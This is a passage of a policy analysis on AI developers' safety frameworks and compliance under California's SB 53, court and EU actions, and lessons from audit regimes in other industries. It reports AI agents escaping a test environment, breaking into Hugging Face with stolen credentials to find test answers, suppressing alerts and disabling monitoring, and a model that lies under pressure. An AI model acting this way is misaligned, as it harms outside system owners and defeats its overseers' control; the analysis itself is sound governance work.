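The dispute is about what that rating required. The framework provides for safeguards against misalignment, meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its true abilities or sabotages safety research. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards". But Gallagher points out that on page 29 the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

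*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports two readings of when OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards. According to the Midas Project, a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified its meaning. OpenAI's tests showed no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

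OpenAI therefore has to be right about both the meaning of the framework and the abilities of the model. Several outsiders who follow the company closely sided with the Midas Project on the framework's meaning. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive test of the model's long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project argued that the proxies were inconclusive, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

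Internal records could settle most of this dispute. If OpenAI's staff had written down the narrower reading before they knew how the model would score, the company's account would be credible. If the reading first appeared after the High rating, it would look much more like a revision of the framework, and SB 53 requires companies to publish and justify material revisions. The proxy test results and the Safety Advisory Group's written recommendation would show how close the model came to the autonomy threshold. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

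SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false statements about compliance, but not a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI sincerely misread its framework, the exemption could therefore excuse what it wrote in the system card, but not a missing safeguard.

The critics have the stronger argument about timing. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it at any point before the launch. Instead, it published its clarification with the model, so nobody outside the company could object to the narrower reading until the model was available.

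### Omission: the missing risk tiers and Google's Deep Think

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, which has been its SB 53 document since May 2026, to assess each new model in four categories of risk and assign it a tier from one to three in each. The categories are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

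OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. None of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the Governance Framework explains how its practices fit particular regulations. The system cards reported results under the Preparedness Framework, including a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra.

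This is a reasonable answer for cyberattacks, since a reader can guess that a model with the top rating on one scale would get the top tier on the other. It does not work for loss of control, one of the risks SB 53 names, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category and readers have no rating to translate. The missing tier for harmful manipulation matters less under California law, because most manipulation would fall outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk.

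The important question is whether OpenAI assigned the tiers without publishing them. If it never assigned them, it broke its own framework. If it did assign them, it kept that promise but may have failed in its separate duty to summarise, for each new model, the risk assessments it carried out under the framework. OpenAI could answer most of the accusation by producing twelve dated entries from its records, one for each of the four categories in each of the three releases, with the evidence behind each tier.

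The dispute about Google's Deep Think also depends on unpublished records. Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzle-solving, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

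When the Midas Project asked for the new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's additional evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the public had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

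The comparison of scores is a little unfair, because Deep Think uses more computation on each question than the ordinary model. But Google's promise covers a material increase in performance, whatever the cause, and a score that more than doubles surely deserves at least a check. If Google did the additional evaluations before 12 February, it probably kept its promise, which was to evaluate and not necessarily to publish, and its first answer was merely confusing. If it did them after the Midas Project asked, it launched Deep Think before doing them.

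If Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model card probably came a week after SB 53's deadline for a transparency report. Google's deployment logs would show which model Deep Think was using, but nobody outside the company can inspect them.

### Breach: xAI's 50% threshold

The clearest case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its August 2025 framework set a limit on dishonesty using MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. According to Gallagher, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

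xAI did not defend itself by disputing the score. It argued that the threshold did not apply because Grok Code Fast 1 was designed for coding. Gallagher describes the rule without any such exception, and replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. She seems right about the risk. A coding model that falsely reports that it has tested a program can do real damage, perhaps more than a chatbot that lies in conversation.

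A reader can settle this case with almost no internal evidence, using only the framework, the score and the release date. If the framework had no exception for coding models, xAI released a model it had promised not to release. The release would still not have violated SB 53, because Governor Newsom had not yet signed it. Apart from a possible claim under consumer law, the only sanction was bad publicity.

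xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. On its face this complied, but the margin means little. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that lies about half the time has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

so a model whose true rate was 51% could easily score 49%. A company could also run the test several times with slightly different settings and report the best result. If the threshold is to mean much, the framework would have to specify how many runs count and require a result clearly below the limit. A model that lies in 49% of cases is not obviously safe either, although that is an objection to where xAI set the threshold and not to whether xAI complied with it.

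### A gap in the law: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but agents running on the models escaped. OpenAI said the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

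Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state considered the hack at Hugging Face to be below SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack looks like something that a law on frontier AI should require a company to report, but the definition of a critical safety incident suggests why the state reached that view. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and nobody reported any of these at Hugging Face.

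The remaining kind, deception aimed at the developer's own controls, is a closer fit. The law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it. A regulator could have argued that agents capable of escaping had shown the materially increased risk that the law also requires. It would also have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than just found a flaw in the containment. So the gap comes partly from the statute's text and partly from how cautiously officials read it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, thinks the governor was wrong to choose the narrower law.

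The incident also reopened the February dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The company had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need these safeguards. If OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required them in July and they were missing, the company violated it. But by July the framework was only a voluntary document, which SB 53 probably does not enforce.

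### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC (the company's for-profit arm) and the OpenAI Foundation. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the Civil Code's public nuisance rules. The title page does not cite SB 53.

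In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) explains how the state applies the Unfair Competition Law to the facts. The state alleges that OpenAI acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance, and unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards that match the risk. It also alleges fraud, claiming that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and that its agents got into other people's systems through impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials. The claim about agents is more novel because it treats an agent's deception of a computer system as a deceptive act by the company.

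In its nuisance claim, the state alleges that the breaches interfered with people's free use of their property, and that OpenAI's practices endanger Californians with internet-connected devices. Vinyas points out that other states suing OpenAI mostly treat deceived ChatGPT users as the victims. In California's suit, the victims are the owners of the systems the agents attacked and the public at large.

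The state cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, made over nearly a decade, to argue that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI had also told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

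Even OpenAI's later disclosures appear in the complaint. According to Boone, Bonta cites the company's early October report that agents deployed inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites research it published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is close to the accusation that SB 53 was written to allow, but the attorney general brings it under a law that does not require OpenAI to have such policies. To prove it, he will have to identify particular policies and show what staff did instead. The deception claim will require him to compare dated assurances with the state of the testing environment at the time. The complaint makes these allegations "on information and belief", and they are so far unproven.

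The older law is stricter than SB 53 in one respect. A statement can be fraudulent under the Unfair Competition Law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive anyone. The good-faith exemption in SB 53 would not protect OpenAI against this claim. The older law also allows a court to order changes in how the company works, which probably matters more to the state than the fines. The penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be

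80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. The sum could be far larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement, or every person who received one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

Earlier that month, a group of non-profits used the same law against a wider set of companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other organisations, relies heavily on the companies' warnings. The plaintiffs treat these as admissions that the companies know they cannot control what they are building. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's statement to investors that the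 whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

Using warnings in this way gives companies a reason to make fewer frank statements, since they can expect to see them quoted in a complaint. The argument from broken assurances is less likely to discourage frankness, because a company can avoid it by keeping its assurances accurate. The non-profits face another obstacle because, unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property.

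### What OpenAI gave the investigators

California Attorney General Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications describing selected incidents. It allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, which the complaint calls stonewalling.

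The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The difference between the two numbers does not prove that OpenAI lied. The company might have published only the incidents that affected outside systems, or those it had finished investigating, and SB 53 does not require it to publish incidents of this kind. The important question is whether OpenAI stated or implied that its list of 27 was complete. A full incident log showing when the company found each incident would help considerably in answering that. If the suit reaches pretrial discovery, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce one.

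OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident, publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

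Pusateri's point about other labs is a fair complaint about selective enforcement but a weak defence. If OpenAI told the public that its testing environment was secure when it was not, it does not help that a competitor's was also insecure. His claim of constructive engagement contradicts the state's account, and the two sides' correspondence should show who is right.

Vinyas finds the order California requests somewhat underspecified. Other states have asked for more concrete measures, from mandatory disclosure of incidents to a halt on developing new models until third parties verify the safeguards. A judgment could take years. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that the suit would move fast enough to have any effect unless California sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues.

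### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has been asking about the same kind of incident. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) said that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Both had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. A formal investigation would not mean that the Commission had found a violation.

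The Commission may have to show that the AI Act applies to the tests before it can decide whether either company managed its risks properly. Some lawyers argue that the tests are covered by an exemption for research. The Act's narrow exclusion for purely scientific research is hard to apply to a company that intends to sell its models. A more promising exclusion for the companies covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

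The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, which suggests something the company planned. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is plainly acting in the real world, but OpenAI could say that it planned a laboratory test and had an accident. The Commission could reply that developers of models with systemic risk must manage that risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and that both companies accepted this when they signed the Code of Practice. However, the Code is a way of meeting the Act's duties and cannot extend them to activities that the Act excludes.

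The exclusion for work before release would be hard to invoke if the agents were running on a model already on sale in Europe. OpenAI's July test used experimental versions, which helps the company, although the Commission could argue that a new version of an existing model is still the same model under the Act. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a developer might not have to tell the AI Office about a break-in by an unreleased model during testing.

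## Real controls and paper compliance: evidence from other industries

The disputes over AI frameworks are too few and too recent to show whether writing rules down changes how a developer behaves. Chemical plants and listed companies have worked under similar requirements for decades. Researchers have measured some of the effects and found that documentation sometimes improved conduct and sometimes made no visible difference.

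### Pollution plans, compulsory and voluntary

American manufacturing plants that handle large amounts of toxic chemicals have had to report their releases every year since 1987. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, so researchers can follow thousands of plants over time.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used the inventory to study management-based planning laws for toxic chemicals that 14 states adopted in the 1990s. She compared just over 31,000 plants, some covered by such laws and some not. The covered plants made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to engage in source reduction, which means changing a process so that it creates less waste.

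This is good evidence that compulsory planning can change conduct even when the company controls the plan. It fits the case in Coglianese and Lazer's model in which a firm would profit from acting on a plan but expects too little benefit to make one voluntarily. A plant has paid for any solvent that escapes up its chimney, so a manager who has to look for waste may well find savings.

The study relies on releases that plants report themselves, and a state that passes a planning law may also be doing other things to reduce pollution. Weight is a crude measure, because a plant could switch to a smaller quantity of something more poisonous. A plant could also appear to improve by cutting its use of a chemical to just under 10,000 pounds a year, the threshold at which users must report it. But the increase in source reduction suggests that at least some of the change was real.

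The chemical industry's programme did less well. The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year and their chief executives signed the results. No outsider had to verify them, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. The voluntary AI frameworks that followed the Seoul summit worked in much the same way.

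King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using data from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of business, and scored it by the difference:

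relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members, perhaps because they needed the programme's good reputation more. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that membership made firms worse. The difference lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, although that test depends heavily on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But no version of the analysis showed that the programme helped.

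The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but only the comparison with non-members shows that this decline did not prove Responsible Care worked. Without that comparison, the association could have used the same data to present a much more flattering picture, and a member could have mistakenly cited its own falling emissions as proof of the program's success.

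The voluntary programme and the compulsory rules could look very similar on paper. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, class Responsible Care with the federal rule on chemical accidents, because both directly target how firms manage themselves. Legal compulsion probably explains part of the better results in Bennear's study, but the two studies are not directly comparable. They measured pollution differently, and firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, whereas few plants would have chosen their state for its planning law.

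### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Those that had made this commitment were more likely to keep it when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing willingness to comply but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

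The study is observational, so facilities that volunteered without a threat may already have been more conscientious. Still, the combination of close surveillance and few explicit threats is interesting because SB 53 takes nearly the opposite approach, with penalties but no inspections.

Customers can help monitor compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified under ISO management standards. The firms chose how fully to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. A large business that buys access to an AI model could apply similar pressure, though it will usually care more about its own data than about catastrophic risk.

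The best-known success is in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that credits INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Operators therefore knew that they could lose their right to run a reactor if they ignored their peers.

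Responsible Care later moved in this direction. According to *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an article in the student-run Duke Chronicle, the industry responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The poor results for 1990 to 1996 therefore describe the programme when companies checked themselves.

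### Reports on internal controls

Accounting is a closer parallel to AI frameworks because the required document covers a company's controls, not the amount of harm the company causes. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report each year on whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, based on the tests of design and operation described earlier.

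Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared otherwise similar companies on either side of a $75 million threshold. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than that could delay complying. Those that had to comply reported more conservative earnings, which suggests that managers were inflating profits less. But compliance was expensive, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. The design is stronger than that of the pollution studies, although the results may not apply to companies far above the threshold.

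The reports are also informative when they disclose weak controls. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found that companies reporting weak controls had less reliable accruals (accounting entries for money earned or owed that has not yet changed hands) than other companies. When auditors confirmed that a company had fixed the problem, its accruals became more reliable.

A company's report that its controls are effective is less reliable than an admission that they are weak. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and that share declined over time. The rest either missed the weakness or kept quiet about it, even though the requirement existed to make managers look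 for such problems.

The penalties may have encouraged this. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no evidence that companies suffered more for having failed to report a weakness. After a correction, class-action lawsuits and changes of management were more common at companies that had reported one. Reporting a weakness shows that the company knew about it, which helps anyone who sues. AI developers face a similar problem, since California's complaint against OpenAI relies on the company's own disclosures.

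### How paper compliance arises

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of how paperwork comes to be accepted in place of conduct. American civil rights law prohibited employers from discriminating but was vague about what that required. Employers responded by creating things they could show to a court, such as anti-discrimination policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these structures to one another until nearly every large employer had them. Judges and regulators then began to treat employers that had them as compliant, often without asking whether the structures worked.

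Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to a law end up determining much of what it means. She thinks this can happen even when employers are sincere, as when a personnel manager believes in a grievance procedure that almost nobody dares to use.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the mere presence of such structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiff had little clout, and when they had to rule on organisational features they could not observe. The sample excludes the many disputes that settled, and a judge who credits a good grievance procedure is not always wrong. But the finding about unobservable features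 is worrying for AI, where a court may have to decide whether a safety committee had real power to stop a launch.

Frontier AI went through the early stages of this process in about three years, as states wrote into law the safety frameworks that companies had invented. It is too early to say whether judges will treat a framework as proof that a company took care.

People inside an organisation can also stop distinguishing the document from the thing it describes. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, probably because fuel leaked onto a hot pipe after mid-air refuelling. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence over the previous few years, should have identified this danger.

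Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those responsible generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they already believed. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. The ministry's project team did not check properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

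He wanted to keep such documents but make them shorter, and to have them written by people who knew the aircraft and would use the results. This supports the concern that Barrett and colleagues raised about AI safety cases, although one disaster cannot show how often the method fails, because safety cases that prevent accidents rarely get an inquiry.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The closest AI precedent is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must commission a bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify the candidates. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor".

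The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 calls for further investigation. The city's law sets no minimum, so the owner of a tool with a very low ratio can still comply by publishing it.

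For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as a job applicant might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, drawn mainly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (3%). Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

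These figures do not prove mass disobedience, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much their recruiters deferred to the score. Each employer decides for itself whether its use is covered. According to ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, several companies set their audits aside after the city clarified this definition, reasoning that people had enough say in their decisions.

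An employer with no audit online might therefore have no such tool, have a tool outside the law's scope, or be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* is named after this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't. Eighteen audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers had tools within the law's scope, but 9% if 200 did. The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

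The published audits were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that mark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because the maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Gerchick et al. (2025) found only 44 published reports in total by early November 2024.

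Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law over its first two years. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the department reviewed the published material of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

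The comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing. Applicants often did not know that a tool had assessed them, so they had no reason to complain. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including that it interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

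SB 53 avoids the worst of this. Its coverage depends on computation and revenue, so a company cannot escape it by describing its decision-making differently, and a large developer with no framework on its website would be in obvious breach. But outsiders can still struggle to tell whether other missing documents are violations. If a powerful new model has no transparency report, only the developer may know whether it used enough computation to need one. A missing summary of internal use is just as ambiguous, because the company may never have assessed the risk.

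### What carries over to frontier AI

Under the planning laws that Bennear studied, plants could measure their releases and often saved money by reducing waste. AI laws mostly lack these advantages. No inventory records how much catastrophic risk a developer creates each year, and incident reports are a poor substitute because severe incidents are rare. Good security protects a developer's most valuable property, so a mandatory security plan might work much as planning did in chemical plants. A plan may be less likely to make a company delay a profitable model, because the company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to other people.

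Outside scrutiny seems to matter in nearly every case. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that regimes work less well if they lack a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or the means to enforce it. These are case studies, and they concern security rather than safety in general, but New York's hiring law fits the pattern. The city had an independent audit requirement and daily fines, but still missed most of the potential violations in the cases it reviewed. The European Commission's power to test models itself is closer to what worked in nuclear power than California's reliance on penalties is.

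The small number of frontier developers is partly an advantage. A regulator can get to know each company well, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did, and the developers share a reputation. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it harder for every other developer to claim that its tests were secure, much as the Bhopal disaster damaged chemical companies that had no part in it. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, so a plant that spent more on safety did not lose its customers to a careless rival. Frontier developers compete fiercely, which was Anthropic's main reason for loosening its promise to pause.

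The small number of companies also makes it very hard to learn whether the laws work. Bennear studied tens of thousands of plants, and King and Lenox had a large group of non-members for comparison. Researchers studying SB 53 will have only a handful of large developers, nearly all subject to the same rules at the same time. If the developers' conduct improves, researchers won't be able to say with much confidence that the law caused it.

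Fast technical change is one of the main reasons to let companies write their own rules, but it also makes what they write go out of date sooner. An annual report suits accounting controls, which change little from year to year, but a model's test results can be out of date within weeks. Procedures stay current longer than results, so a record showing that the company retests after every significant change is probably more useful than any single set of scores.

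Frontier AI also has no long accident record from which developers could learn which controls matter. Nuclear operators could study Three Mile Island and check whether their own plants had the same faults, but AI developers have to choose their danger thresholds largely by argument. However, the Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying made its safety case worse, because the people writing it took that record as proof that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a much shorter record.

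## What makes a check independent

New York City's hiring law required an "independent auditor", and the city's rules barred anyone who had helped to build the tool or who worked for the employer or the vendor. But the employer still picked the auditor and paid it, and several employers kept the results to themselves. A checker can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so it helps to ask five separate questions:

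- Who chooses the checker?
- Who pays?
- What may the checker see?
- What may it publish?
- Who wrote the standard it checks against?

If a company can replace its checker or withhold the fee, the checker has a reason to be lenient. A checker with no such reason may still miss a problem because it cannot see the relevant records, or may find one but have no right to tell anybody. Even an honest and well-informed checker can only report whether the company met the standard that applies to it, and that standard may be very low.

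### Four kinds of checker

An internal auditor works for the company. A commissioned reviewer is an outsider whom the company invites. A licensed verifier, or independent verification organisation, is a private body that the state has approved to assess AI systems or developers. A government inspector works for the state. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though cases vary.

| | Who chooses? | Who pays? | What may it see? | What may it publish? | Who wrote the standard? |
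|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The company, ideally its board | The company | In principle, everything | Usually nothing; it reports to the board | Mostly the company |
| Commissioned reviewer | The company | Usually the company | What the company agrees to show | What the company agrees to release | The company, or the reviewer |
| Licensed verifier | Usually the company, from an approved list | Usually the company | What the licence or law requires | A certificate, and reports to the state | The state sets goals; the verifier writes the details |
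| Government inspector | The state | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | What the law lets it demand | What the law allows | Usually the state |

A government inspector depends least on the company for appointment and pay, but may learn less than the company's own staff, as happened at the Australian drug plant that Braithwaite described.

Internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries, but they can see far more than most outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal audit works in banks and listed companies. A Chief Audit Executive proposes a plan based on the company's biggest risks, the board approves it, and the auditors report to the board directly.

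Such audits could cover three layers of an AI developer's work. For the model, auditors would check whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can really do. For the surrounding systems, they would examine access controls, monitoring and the security of model weights. For governance, they would check whether the safety committee, the release conditions and the rules on overriding those conditions work as described. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about models to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways around safeguards. Findings about governance last longer and take fewer scarce specialists to produce, but reveal less about how dangerous a model is.

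Governance audits seem best suited to checking whether a company follows its safety framework. An internal auditor could check whether the file for each of the last ten launches contains a dated test result and a signed decision, which no outsider can do from a system card. Yet Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance at AI developers covers compliance with frameworks. Developers mostly commission tests of particular models and obtain security certificates. The EU's Code of Practice may change this, because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

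Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three releases, most of them months after launch. They also discuss quarterly and continuous audits, which would interrupt the teams doing the work more often. More frequent audits would still be of little direct use to the public, because the board can keep the findings private. Boards in founder-led companies may also be reluctant to act on the findings.

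### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state requires a yearly environmental audit of every plant with a high potential to pollute. Private auditors visit the plant, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the usual arrangement, the plant chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the next year if it disliked the figures.

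Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment on 473 of these plants. About half carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
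- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of each auditor's readings. These visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

The usual audit system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

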